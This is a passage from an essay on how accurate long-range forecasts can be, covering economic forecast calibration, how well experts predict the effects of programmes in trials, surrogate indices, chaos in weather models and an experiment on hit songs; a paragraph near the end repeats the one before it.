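| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 30% |
| Economy | 91 | 18% |

Only the economic forecasts did clearly worse than the others. The standard error for energy is about 8 percentage points, so the gap between energy and population could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the forecasts come from the same few documents. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did poorly in general, so Mullins leaves open whether the economy is harder to predict or only had worse forecasters.

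The 30% rule also distorts comparisons between subjects because it measures every error in years, which turns a small error in a slowly growing quantity into a long delay. If a forecast is 1% too high and the quantity grows by 0.1% a year, the quantity reaches the predicted level ten years late, and a 25-year forecast fails. If computing power doubles every two years, a 25-year forecast that is 100% too high is only two years late and succeeds.

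Two forecasts of slowly changing quantities were off by less than 5% after 20 years or more. One, published in 1980, had world population growing from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was 4% too high, whereas assuming no change from 1975 would have given a figure 33% too low. The other, from 1972, put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million in 2000, about 3% above the actual figure of about 370.

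These errors are small partly because population and carbon dioxide are *stocks*. The population of 2000 was the population of 1975 plus 25 years of births minus 25 years of deaths, and the 1975 population already made up most of the total. If we count only the change, the population forecast was too high by about an eighth. The carbon dioxide forecast was too high by about a quarter, since the level rose by about 43 parts per million instead of the predicted 53. Two forecasts are far too few to show how accurate such forecasts usually are, and these two may not be typical, since Muehlhauser chose them because they were precise.

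Population is harder to forecast for smaller places than for the whole world, because people move between cities and governments redraw city boundaries, neither of which changes the world total. In a 1969 United Nations report on urban and rural population growth, 17 of 40 forecasts were right. Energy forecasts depend on choices that can change faster than birth rates. A 1977 international workshop on energy strategies made 15 forecasts for 1985 to 2000, and 5 were right.

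The IPCC's first report, from 1990, had a success rate of 4 out of 15, but this is a poor way to judge climate forecasts. Climate scientists usually predict how much the Earth will warm if emissions follow a given path. If governments or industries then emit less than the path assumed, the temperature will be lower than predicted even if the physics was perfect. We can test the physics by putting the actual emissions into the old model and comparing its warming with what happened, but to test whether anyone could have known the temperature in advance, we have to score the guess about emissions too. The physics alone can be predicted much further ahead than the physics and politics together.

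### A calibrated forecast can still be useless

Economic records are long enough to test long-range forecasts. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used about 150 years of annual data on ten quantities in up to 18 countries. They used only the first 48 years of each series, for example 1871 to 1918, to forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then moved forward one year and repeated this until the data ran out.

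Every forecast was a range that should contain the truth 68% of the time. Their six statistical models differ mainly in how long they assume a change will last. Three of them show the contrast well:

- The *long-run average* model treats each year as a fresh draw around the past average.
- The *fading* model (economists call it an AR(1)) assumes that a fixed share of this year's departure from the average carries over to next year.
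- The *random walk* model assumes that changes never fade, so the best guess is the latest value and the range widens every year.

The table shows the median share of outcomes that fell inside the range, and the range's median width compared with that of the long-run average model. "Steady" quantities, such as economic growth, inflation and population growth, tend to return to an average, while "drifting" quantities, such as interest rates and exchange rates, may not.

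| | Inside range, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Width, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady** | | | | | | |
| Long-run average | 50% | 42% | 27% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fading | 70% | 66% | 54% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% | 6.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 |
| **Drifting** | | | | | | |
| Long-run average | 13% | 9% | 4% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fading | 55% | 40% | 31% | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
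| Random walk | 70% | 72% | 78% | 2.9 | 6.5 | 12.3 |

For steady quantities, the fading model's range contains the true value close to 68% of the time at 10 and 25 years, and it is only about 1.5 times as wide as the long-run average model's. The random walk's range is so wide that it almost always contains the true value, whereas most human forecasters give ranges that are too narrow.

For drifting quantities, the random walk is the best calibrated of the three, with 72% at 25 years, but its range is 6.5 times as wide as the long-run average model's. NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* summarises an earlier version of the work, in which the projected range was 1% to 2% a year for American labour productivity growth and −1.7% to 3.7% for long-term interest rates. Both ranges may be equally well calibrated, but the second is little help in deciding whether the government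 can afford to borrow, because it includes both being paid to borrow and paying a substantial rate.

A forecast is *informative* to the extent that it rules out possible outcomes. Lunsford and West measure the trade-off between calibration and informativeness with the Winkler score, which adds the width of the forecast range to a penalty for missing, so lower scores are better. For a 68% range, the penalty is 2/0.32, or 6.25, times the distance between the range and an outcome that falls outside it. For drifting quantities forecast 25 years ahead, the random walk scored 0.83 times as much as the long-run average model, and the fading model scored 0.79 times as much. The random walk was calibrated, yet it did slightly worse than the fading model, whose range contained the truth only 40% of the time, because the random walk's wider range added about as much to its score as it saved in penalties.

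The results also varied widely around the medians. For drifting quantities at 25 years, the share inside the range ran from 39% to 84% across the middle half of the random walk's results. The forecast periods overlap heavily, and Lunsford and West note that each series contains at most four separate 25-year periods and two separate 50-year ones. Countries shared the same depressions and world wars, so adding countries adds fewer independent tests than it seems to.

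Lunsford and West found no model that was well calibrated at 50 years for either kind of quantity. The journal version of their paper (2026) repeats the finding that some models are reasonably calibrated at 10 and 25 years. This is fairly good evidence that simple rules can give reliable ranges about 25 years ahead, but that they become unreliable at about 50 years, well short of the far future.

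Professional forecasters seem to think that long-run economic averages can drift. Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025), in *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, studied individual forecasts of 16 American economic variables from 1998 to 2016. The forecasters often changed their predictions for 6 to 11 years ahead, and tended to do so when they changed their near-term ones. If they had thought that the economy always returned to a known average, a surprising quarter would not have changed their long-range forecasts.

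### What makes some things predictable for longer

The fading model allows us to work out how much inertia helps. Let ρ be the share of a departure from the average that carries over to the next year. After *h* years, the share left is ρ^h, and the skill of a forecast for that single year, compared with always predicting the average, is

skill = ρ^(2h).

Lunsford and West's median estimate of ρ, the measure of inertia, is 0.24 for growth in GDP per person, 0.81 for population growth and 0.96 for investment as a share of GDP. At ten years, this gives a skill of practically zero for GDP growth, 0.015 for population growth and 0.44 for investment, which falls to 0.13 at 25 years. By this measure, even a small increase in inertia greatly extends the predictability horizon, although predictability eventually runs out for any ρ below 1. Demographers can forecast population better than this formula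 does because they also know people's ages.

*Averaging* helps because good and bad years partly cancel out. A single year's growth depends on recessions that nobody can foresee. If the years were independent, the average of 25 of them would vary only a fifth as much as one year does. This is why the range for productivity growth can be as narrow as 1% to 2%.

A narrow range of growth rates becomes a wide range of output as growth compounds. At 1% a year, output per hour grows 1.6-fold in 50 years, and at 2% it grows 2.7-fold. After 500 years, the figures are about 145-fold and 20,000-fold. Someone could know the growth rate to within half a percentage point and still have almost no idea how rich people will be in 2500.

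Forecasts based on physical law can reach the furthest ahead, as with eclipses, because the laws do not change and people can't interfere with them. Where people can interfere, as with emissions, we can forecast only as far ahead as we can predict what people will do. The steady improvement of computers is a weaker kind of regularity, because nothing guaranteed in 1967 that it would continue, and we remember the trend partly because it did.

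Some things longtermists care about, such as the path of an asteroid or the population in 2050, have these features, but most of the important ones don't. A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the collapse of a political order is a single event, so there is nothing to average over. Each would depend on a few people's decisions, and some would probably involve technologies that no forecaster has listed yet. The good record of world population forecasts gives very little reason to trust anyone's forecast of a world government.

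The population of 2050 is easy to predict largely because inertia makes it hard to change. A philanthropist who wants to improve the future would do better to work on something less settled, where a modest push might matter, but old forecasts help least there.

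## Predicting what an action will change

Neither the old forecasts of technology, population and the economy nor Tetlock's studies show whether people can predict what an action will change. Tetlock's experts judged whether Pakistan would declare itself a nuclear power, but not how much a treaty or a sanction would alter the odds. The economist David Rhys Bernard pointed out this gap in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a request for research money on the crowdfunding website Manifund. He wrote that most research was about state forecasts (what will happen), but that impact forecasts (what an action will change) matter more to people who want to improve the world.

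### Knowing the difference without knowing the outcome

Let Y₁ be the outcome if someone acts and Y₀ the outcome if they don't. A state forecast predicts whichever outcome will occur, while an impact forecast predicts the difference, Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because only one of the two outcomes ever occurs for a given person or country. A randomised controlled trial gets round this by assigning a treatment by lottery. The two groups are then alike on average, so the gap between their average results estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀. The chance events that make each person's future unpredictable affect both groups and mostly cancel out.

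The ISIS-2 trial, reported in 1988, randomly assigned 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks to take aspirin or a dummy pill. Over the next five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group and 11.8% of the dummy-pill group died of heart disease, strokes or related causes. The gap is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A doctor who had read the results could confidently predict that aspirin would save about 24 lives in every thousand such patients.

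The same knowledge hardly helps predict who will die. Suppose one forecaster gives every patient in the trial the overall death rate of 10.6%, and another gives 9.4% to those on aspirin and 11.8% to the rest. The second forecaster's Brier score is less than 0.2% better than the first's. By the methods of the previous sections, the second forecaster has almost no skill, even though knowing aspirin's effect can save thousands of lives.

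Skill at predicting what will happen doesn't imply skill at predicting what an action will change. An economist who predicts that output will grow at about its usual rate will often be close, without knowing whether a tax cut helps. If growth typically strays from its average by 2 percentage points in a year and the tax cut adds 0.2, an economist who thinks the cut reduces growth by 0.2 will be only slightly less accurate than one who knows its true effect. Recessions will cause much larger errors, and nobody can rerun the year without the tax cut to expose the mistake.

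The two kinds of knowledge overlap, because some effects depend on the state of the world. Asteroid detection saves nobody if no asteroid is coming, and a vaccine does more good in an epidemic than after one. Long-range state forecasts have a poor record, but such a record, good or bad, does not by itself show whether people can predict the effects of their actions, so that question requires separate evidence.

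### How well people predict the results of trials

Trials provide such evidence, because researchers can ask for predictions before anyone knows the results. Economists set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post their study designs and other people forecast the results. The site now lists 150 studies and 76,313 predictions. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses the 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Of these projects, 66 had results to compare with the forecasts. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well.

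These findings are compatible because a forecaster can misjudge the size of every effect and still rank the effects correctly. If three programmes have effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 and someone predicts 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, each forecast is twice the true effect, but it is still clear which programme works best. Anyone who knew about the usual exaggeration could halve the forecasts and be exactly right.

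Academics did slightly better than other forecasters on the platform, but expertise in the relevant field did not help. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had found something similar in a single large experiment. They asked 208 academic experts to predict how 15 ways of motivating people, some with money and some without, would affect effort at a dull typing task. The experts' average forecasts for the treatments had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and were more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations, higher academic rank or experience with similar experiments were not more accurate.

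*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares the predictions of 640 behavioural scientists in five studies with crude rules such as "the intervention has no effect". The scientists did no better than the rules and often did worse. They overestimated the effect of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. Experience reduced this bias, but the bias that remained in the most experienced scientists was larger than the difference between them and novices. The paper recommends starting from the usual size of such effects (the base rate) and adjusting from there.

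Predicting "no effect" is usually close to correct because most nudges do little. But the prediction is the same for every programme, so it can't help a donor or government choose between two of them, which is what they usually have to do.

Nicholas Otis tested whether experts can predict which of two policies will have the larger effect. For *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, he collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large trials in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. The programmes ranged from psychotherapy to COVID-19 vaccination campaigns. When comparing two policies, individual experts gave the higher forecast to the one with the larger effect 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

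Otis then drew crowds of 1 to 30 experts at random, thousands of times, and had each crowd choose the policy with the higher average forecast. Crowds of ten chose correctly about 83% of the time and crowds of 30 about 86%. For pairs whose measured effects differed clearly, crowds of 30 reached 92%.

Most of the gain comes from the first ten people, which suggests that experts share some of their mistakes. If their errors were independent and every pair of policies were equally hard to rank, an individual rate of 65% would rise to about 89% for ten people and 98% for 30. The actual figures are lower, partly because some pairs are so close that the trial itself may have ranked them wrongly. The rest of the shortfall is probably error that the whole profession shares, which asking more experts won't remove.

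### Forecasts of effects after five years or more

Most of these trials measured their results within weeks or months. To study longer periods, Bernard and the psychologist Philipp Schoenegger used seven trials that had measured an effect after at least five years. They collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 experienced forecasters, academics and members of the public.

The design saved years of waiting because the long-run results were due soon. The only published results came from an early survey, typically about two years after the trial began, so someone predicting the ten-year result was making roughly an eight-year forecast, which Bernard could score within months.

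Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than the public on every measure. Participants gave a best guess and a range of likely effects. The forecasters' and academics' best guesses were off by about the same amount, but the forecasters did better on the logarithmic score, which also takes the range into account.

The two scores can disagree. Suppose two people both guess that a programme will raise incomes by 0.10 standard deviations, one with a standard error of 0.05 and the other with 0.20, and the true figure is 0.30. Their best guesses are equally wrong, but the logarithmic score, where lower is better, is 5.9 for the confident person and −0.2 for the cautious one. The experienced forecasters had this kind of advantage. Every group was overconfident and poorly calibrated, but they were less so.

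Yet neither the forecasters nor the academics consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Bernard and Schoenegger also gave randomly chosen participants advice on good forecasting or extra details about the programme or its location, and found no evidence that any of it improved accuracy. They conclude that long-run effects are extremely difficult to forecast and that people's forecasts are hard to improve.

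The study collected many forecasts, but they covered only seven trials, so a group that happened to be right about two of them could look much better overall. There were probably few experienced forecasters as well. Bernard had raised $3,000 to pay 30 of them $50 an hour for about two hours' work, but Manifund records that he spent only $1,100, enough to pay 11 people at that rate.

Bernard also wanted to learn how accuracy falls with the forecast horizon, which is hard to measure for impact forecasts. If a programme's effect fades to nothing, someone who always guesses a small effect will make smaller errors at ten years than at two, without knowing any more about the later date. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* predicts effects between 1 and 20 years out statistically, using data from trials in poor countries rather than people's guesses. It finds that the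 predictions get noisier only gradually as the horizon lengthens.

How much should a noisier prediction count? Suppose we start out believing that a programme's effect is probably near zero, with a spread (standard deviation) of τ, and then receive a prediction whose error has a spread of σ. If both spreads follow a bell curve, our best estimate is

prediction × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

A predicted effect counts for 80% of its size if the prediction's error is half as large as the spread of effects we initially thought plausible, and for 20% if the error is twice as large as that spread. A long-run effect predicted to be four times as big as a short-run one could then count the same, since 4 × 20% = 1 × 80%. Long-run predictions can therefore still deserve weight, but only if the predicted effects grow faster than this discount. Evidence that error grows slowly over 20 years helps with choices about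 the next 20 years, but nobody has checked whether it keeps growing slowly over 200.

### Predicting late results from early ones

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has recommended treating children for intestinal worms mostly because of one Kenyan trial, which found higher adult incomes and food consumption 15 years later. Following thousands of people for 15 years is expensive, and donors can't wait that long for every programme. Researchers can instead measure early outcomes and use them to estimate later ones, an approach Bernard explained in a 2019 talk.

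An early outcome that stands in for a late one is a *surrogate*. Doctors have long used single surrogates, such as blood pressure for heart disease. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues extended the method in 2019 to many surrogates at once, which they combined into a *surrogate index*. For a scholarship trial whose organisers want to know its effect on income at age 30, the steps would be:

1. Run the trial and measure several early outcomes, such as school attendance, test scores and years of schooling.
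2. Find a separate set of data on people whose early outcomes and income at 30 are both known.
3. Use those data to build a model that predicts income at 30 from the early outcomes.
4. Apply the model to everyone in the trial. Each person's predicted income is their surrogate index.
5. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's. The result is the estimated long-run effect.

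The method depends most on the *surrogacy assumption* that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early outcomes in the index. Once we know someone's attendance, scores and schooling, knowing whether they had the scholarship must not help us predict their income. The link between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the trial as in the separate data, which may come from another decade or country.

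When surrogacy fails, the surrogate estimate can be too low or even have the wrong sign. Suppose the scholarship adds half a year of schooling, and each year of schooling raises annual income by $300. The surrogate estimate is a gain of $150. If the scholarship also introduces students to useful contacts, who raise their income by another $50 without affecting school records, the true effect is $200 and the method misses a quarter of it. If the scholarship instead burdens families with costs that lower later income by $200, the true effect is a loss of $50, but the surrogate estimate is still a gain of $150.

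Athey and her colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme. Using only employment data from the first year and a half, they accurately estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years, and their estimate was more precise than one from the nine-year data. This was a favourable case because the early and late outcomes were both employment.

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, 2020) used early measurements to predict the effects of paying Colombian families that kept their children in school. The predictions were good over five years but poor over ten, because fewer useful early measurements were available for the longer prediction.

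Bernard, Jojo Lee and Victor Yaneng Wang then ran a broader test on nine long-run trials in poor countries. For each trial, they set aside the late results, estimated them from the early outcomes, and compared the estimates with the actual results. They tried several statistical methods, including one they designed, and the surrogate estimates were too low on average with every method. Early measurements rarely capture every way a programme helps, and an omission like the missing contacts in the scholarship example would make an estimate too low.

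Their own method also gave much more precise estimates. Greater precision can outweigh bias, because an estimate's average squared error is its bias squared plus its standard error squared. Suppose waiting for the real results gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 10, while the surrogate method has a standard error of 5 and a bias of −6. The average squared errors are 100 and 61, so the surrogate method is better even before counting the years saved. A sample four times as large halves both standard errors but leaves the bias unchanged. The average squared errors are then 25 and about 42, so the surrogate method is worse.

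Human forecasters tended to overestimate effects, while this method underestimated them. Donors will therefore probably expect too much if they rely on experts' enthusiasm, and may expect too little if they rely on early data. We can't use either tendency to predict how a particular programme will turn out, and a few have turned out very differently from what the early signs suggested.

### Programmes whose later results were a surprise

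The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study began in Massachusetts in 1939 to prevent delinquency. Its organisers matched boys in pairs by age, background and risk of getting into trouble, and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. For about five years, a counsellor visited each chosen boy's family, on average twice a month. Many of these boys also had tutoring, medical care or trips to summer camp.

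Thirty years after the programme ended, the criminologist Joan McCord traced 253 treated participants and 253 untreated ones through court, medical and death records and questionnaires. Most of the treated men who replied said that the programme had helped them, but 182 of the treated men had a criminal record, compared with 183 of the untreated. Among those with records, 78% of the treated men had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the untreated. The treated men were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and those who had died had died younger.

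McCord compared many outcomes, so chance could explain some of the differences, and a gap of 11 percentage points among 365 men is only moderately strong evidence on its own. The finding that the programme did not reduce crime is much firmer than the finding that it caused harm. Even so, the case should worry anyone who judges by impressions, because nobody could have learned from the programme's sensible theory, committed staff or grateful clients that it wasn't working.

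In Tennessee, the early evidence was much more reliable than impressions. From 2009, 2,990 children from low-income families applied to state pre-kindergarten, a year of school for four-year-olds, at sites with more applicants than places. A lottery decided who got an offer. Vanderbilt University researchers tested 1,076 of the children individually. At the end of the year, those who had attended were ahead by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average child from the 50th to the 62nd percentile.

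The other children caught up during kindergarten. Kelley Durkin, Mark Lipsey and colleagues reported in 2022 that the children who had won places did worse on state tests from third to sixth grade, with the widest gap in sixth grade. They also had more disciplinary offences, worse attendance and more referrals to special education. A surrogate index built on test scores at age five would have wrongly predicted a benefit at age 12. A year of early schooling may affect how children feel about school or behave in class in ways that those tests don't measure, which would break the surrogacy assumption.

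Between 1997 and 2003, Boston used lotteries to allocate public preschool places to more than 4,000 four-year-olds. Guthrie Gray-Lobe, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters found no detectable effect on later state test scores, so anyone who relied on the scores would have judged the programme a failure. But attending preschool raised the share of children who went straight from high school to college by about 8 percentage points and reduced juvenile incarceration.

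The fairest comparison with the Massachusetts boys is a programme for young men in Monrovia, Liberia. Christopher Blattman and colleagues recruited 999 men they thought likely to commit crime or violence, and randomly offered them eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. Ten years later, men who had received both scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower on a measure of crime, violence and other antisocial behaviour. Therapy alone had a smaller and less certain effect. Blattman reports on the Social Science Prediction Platform that he surveyed experts before the follow-up, and that both their predictions and the results surprised his team.

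Five years of visits from a counsellor sound more likely to keep a boy out of trouble than eight weeks of therapy and $200. The comparison isn't exact, since the places, decades and ages differ. These cases are famous because they are surprising, so they can't show how often late results contradict early ones. In the nine trials that Bernard, Lee and Wang studied, predictions based on early results usually underestimated the later effects. Those trials may not be typical either, since researchers have more reason to keep following people when a programme looked promising.

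### Effects that a trial can't measure

Longtermists need to know how far this evidence extends. *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?*, a chapter by Bernard and the economist Eva Vivalt in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), examines whether forecasting such distant effects is feasible at all. When he was raising money for his experiment, Bernard said that if it isn't, the expected value of our options would depend mostly on their short-run effects, even if the future could hold enormous value, because we would have no idea which option improved the long run. He added that there was little empirical evidence either way. His experiment has since provided some discouraging evidence, as practised forecasters struggled to beat simple rules at horizons of five to ten years.

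*When Decay Meets Stakes* argues against that pessimism. Long-range priorities can still make sense, it argues, if the stakes grow with the horizon, if people invest in finding and correcting their errors, and if they choose actions whose effects hold up when their model of the world is wrong. In the simplest version, predictive skill shrinks by 2% a year while the stakes grow by 3% a year, so distant effects matter more than near ones. But this assumes that we start with some skill at predicting the effects at stake. The trials measured how well people predicted participants' incomes, crimes and exam results, which are a small part of a programme's effects.

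Predicting a wider effect from a measured result is hard even when the two are closely related. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a trial that tested whether AI language models help people do practical laboratory work in biology. Many forecasters expected a larger effect than the trial found. The institute also asked them, before and after they learned the result, how likely humans were to cause a large-scale disease outbreak. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only slightly, to 0.2%. This response is reasonable because an outbreak also depends on who would want to cause one, what else they would need and how governments would react, none of which the trial measured.

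Longer and larger trials would not close the gap, because a trial measures the difference between two groups and so misses any effect that reaches both equally. Treating some children for worms, for example, also protects untreated children nearby, who pick up fewer worms, so comparing pupils within a school would have understated the benefit in a Kenyan deworming trial. The economists running it instead treated whole schools at different times and looked for lower infection rates in neighbouring schools.

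Researchers could measure how deworming affected untreated people because they knew how worms spread. But a programme that raises incomes may also change how many children people have, whom they marry, how they vote and what they buy, and each of these affects people outside the trial. After a few generations, the descendants of the treated and untreated groups will have married each other, leaving no separate control group.

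## Small causes with large effects in weather and in societies

When the descendants of a programme's participants marry into the rest of the population, the programme's effects spread with them. These effects may fade, or they may grow until the world is quite different from what it would have been without the programme. Scientists understand this kind of growth best in the weather, because they have equations for how air moves and can check a forecast within days.

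### Why tiny differences grow

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, modelled a layer of fluid heated from below. He tracked the strength of the overturning motion (X), the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents (Y), and how unevenly the temperature changed with height (Z). With the values he chose, the equations were

dX/dt = −10X + 10Y

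dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z.

The model's equations contain no randomness, so its state at one moment determines every later state. Yet the fluid in the model reverses its direction of rotation at irregular intervals.

Lorenz gave a general reason to expect such systems to be hard to forecast. A system that stays within certain bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow its earlier course and keep repeating itself. A bounded system that never settles into repetition must therefore have sensitive dependence. Lorenz concluded that predicting the weather far enough ahead is "impossible by any method, unless the present conditions are known exactly".

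Lorenz did not know how far ahead the real atmosphere becomes unpredictable, and wrote that it could be a few days or a few centuries. Lorenz (1975) repeated that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but does not give the rate.

To show how differences grow, Lorenz reduced his model to a rule for numbers between 0 and 1. If the number is below a half, double it. If it is above a half, double it and subtract the result from 2. Here is what happens to two sequences that start a thousandth apart:

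| Step | First sequence | Second sequence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.960 | 0.968 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.320 | 0.256 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.720 | 0.976 | 0.256 |
| 9 | 0.560 | 0.048 | 0.512 |

The gap doubles at every step, so someone who mistook 0.370 for 0.371 would still have a rough forecast after six steps but a worthless one after nine.

In general, an error δ that grows at a steady rate λ becomes δe^(λt) after time t. If Δ is the largest error we can accept, we can set δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solve for the time, which gives the predictability horizon:

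T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose that errors double every two days (λ is about 0.35 per day), that today's measurements are off by 0.5 °C, and that we can accept an error of 4 °C. The error reaches 4 °C after three doublings, so the horizon is six days. If our instruments were a thousand times more accurate, the error would need about ten more doublings, because 2^10 is roughly 1,000, and the horizon would be about 26 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another twenty days. To forecast a year ahead, we would need a starting error about 10^55 times smaller than the error we can accept.

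The formula assumes a perfect model of the atmosphere and applies only while errors are small. Errors stop growing once the forecast is as wrong as a randomly chosen day's weather would be.

### Whether the weather has a fixed limit

According to this formula, better measurements always let us predict further ahead, even if only slightly. Lorenz (1969) proposed in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that, in some fluids, improving the measurements eventually stops helping.

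Air moves on many scales at once, from gusts to waves as wide as a continent. An error in a small eddy spreads to the larger eddies around it, and errors double faster in smaller eddies. If an error takes five days to spread from storms to the whole weather map, and each step up from a smaller scale takes half as long as the step above it, the total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … days, which never exceeds ten. Measuring ever smaller eddies would then extend the forecast by hours, then minutes, then seconds, but never beyond ten days.

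*The real butterfly effect* argues that Lorenz's famous phrase referred to this absolute barrier, not to ordinary sensitive dependence. It is less clear whether the real atmosphere has such a barrier. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the main objection to his 1969 model, that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a spread of energy across scales known as the 5/3 spectrum. The spread matters because if small eddies hold little enough energy, the steps no longer shrink fast enough and the barrier disappears.

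Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the idea of a two-week limit on weather forecasting to a 1966 report on an early global model, though many people credit Lorenz with it. Errors in that model doubled every five days, and at that rate they grow about sevenfold in two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim tested the rule with GraphCast, a weather model that learned from past records instead of solving physical equations. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared a forecast with the weather that followed, made small changes to the starting conditions that would have improved the forecast, and repeated the process. The final changes were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, yet they cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%. When they fitted 61 of the cases over 32 days, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by a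 common standard.

These were hindcasts, so Vonich and Hakim already knew the outcome when they adjusted the starting conditions. They had no way to find the right adjustments in advance. Adding the average adjustment to every case reduced the error by only 1–2%, because most of the helpful adjustments were specific to each day.

The adjustments may also have compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting conditions into another learned model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. Since either adjustment reduces the error, an improvement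 from one doesn't show whether the fault was in the starting conditions or the model. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit, because they may have overfitted the corrections to one particular stretch of weather.

Learned weather models also lack the rapid growth of very small errors that Lorenz thought would limit prediction. In physics-based models, such errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models are chaotic but don't show this fast early growth. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts.

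Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame the training data, which leave out small, fast movements of the air. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead and the one-hour version only 2.0 days ahead, but small errors in the one-hour version grew in a way much closer to that in physics-based models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that a model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small movements without inheriting the errors that those movements amplify.

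The two-week limit on weather forecasts looks less like a law of nature than it once did, but nobody has shown that real forecasts can reach a month. Even if they can, a month is a tiny fraction of the century between now and the far future. If we can foresee the distant future at all, it won't be by tracking every detail forward from today.

### How chaos differs from luck, path dependence and missing data

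Many people call history chaotic when they mean only that it is hard to predict. An outcome can be hard to predict for several reasons:

- *Chaos* in the strict sense means that fixed rules keep magnifying small differences.
- *Luck* means that the outcome depended on an event nobody could foresee. A lottery win can change a family's life without any small difference growing into a large one.
- *Path dependence* means that early events send things down one of several possible courses, which then becomes hard to leave. Once most drivers in a country keep left, each new driver has a strong reason to do the same.
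- *Missing data* means that someone with more information could have predicted the outcome.

Path dependence can look like chaos at first. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. If the first ball is red, the expected share of red balls after any number of further draws is two-thirds, up from a half. But once the urn holds 1,000 balls, each draw changes the share by less than a thousandth. We can't predict the final share at the start, but we can predict it closely after a few hundred draws. Waiting doesn't help like this in a chaotic system, because small differences can keep having large effects.

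Meteorologists measure λ by running a model twice from nearly the same starting point. Lorenz suggested that, as a last resort, they could wait for an *analogue*, a moment when the weather nearly matches an earlier state, and watch how the two courses diverge. Nobody has reliable equations for a whole society, and no two moments in history match closely enough to serve as analogues. We therefore can't put numbers into the horizon formula for a society or show that a society is chaotic in the strict sense, but researchers can still test whether small accidents have large effects.

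### Hit songs, popular posts and children's lives

The best test is to run the same piece of history several times, as Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did for pop music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The researchers split the others at random into eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started from zero.

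Salganik and colleagues ran an online music experiment that divided listeners into separate "worlds", where they could see how many times others in their world had downloaded each song. The worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, but different songs became hits. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who chose without seeing the counts, first in one world and 40th in another. When Salganik and colleagues made social influence stronger, the gap between hits and flops widened and success became harder to predict.

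Missing data about the songs can't explain this, because each song was identical in every world. A few early downloads, which depended on who happened to arrive first, attracted more downloads. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The process resembles the urn more than the weather, because a song with a large lead would probably keep it.

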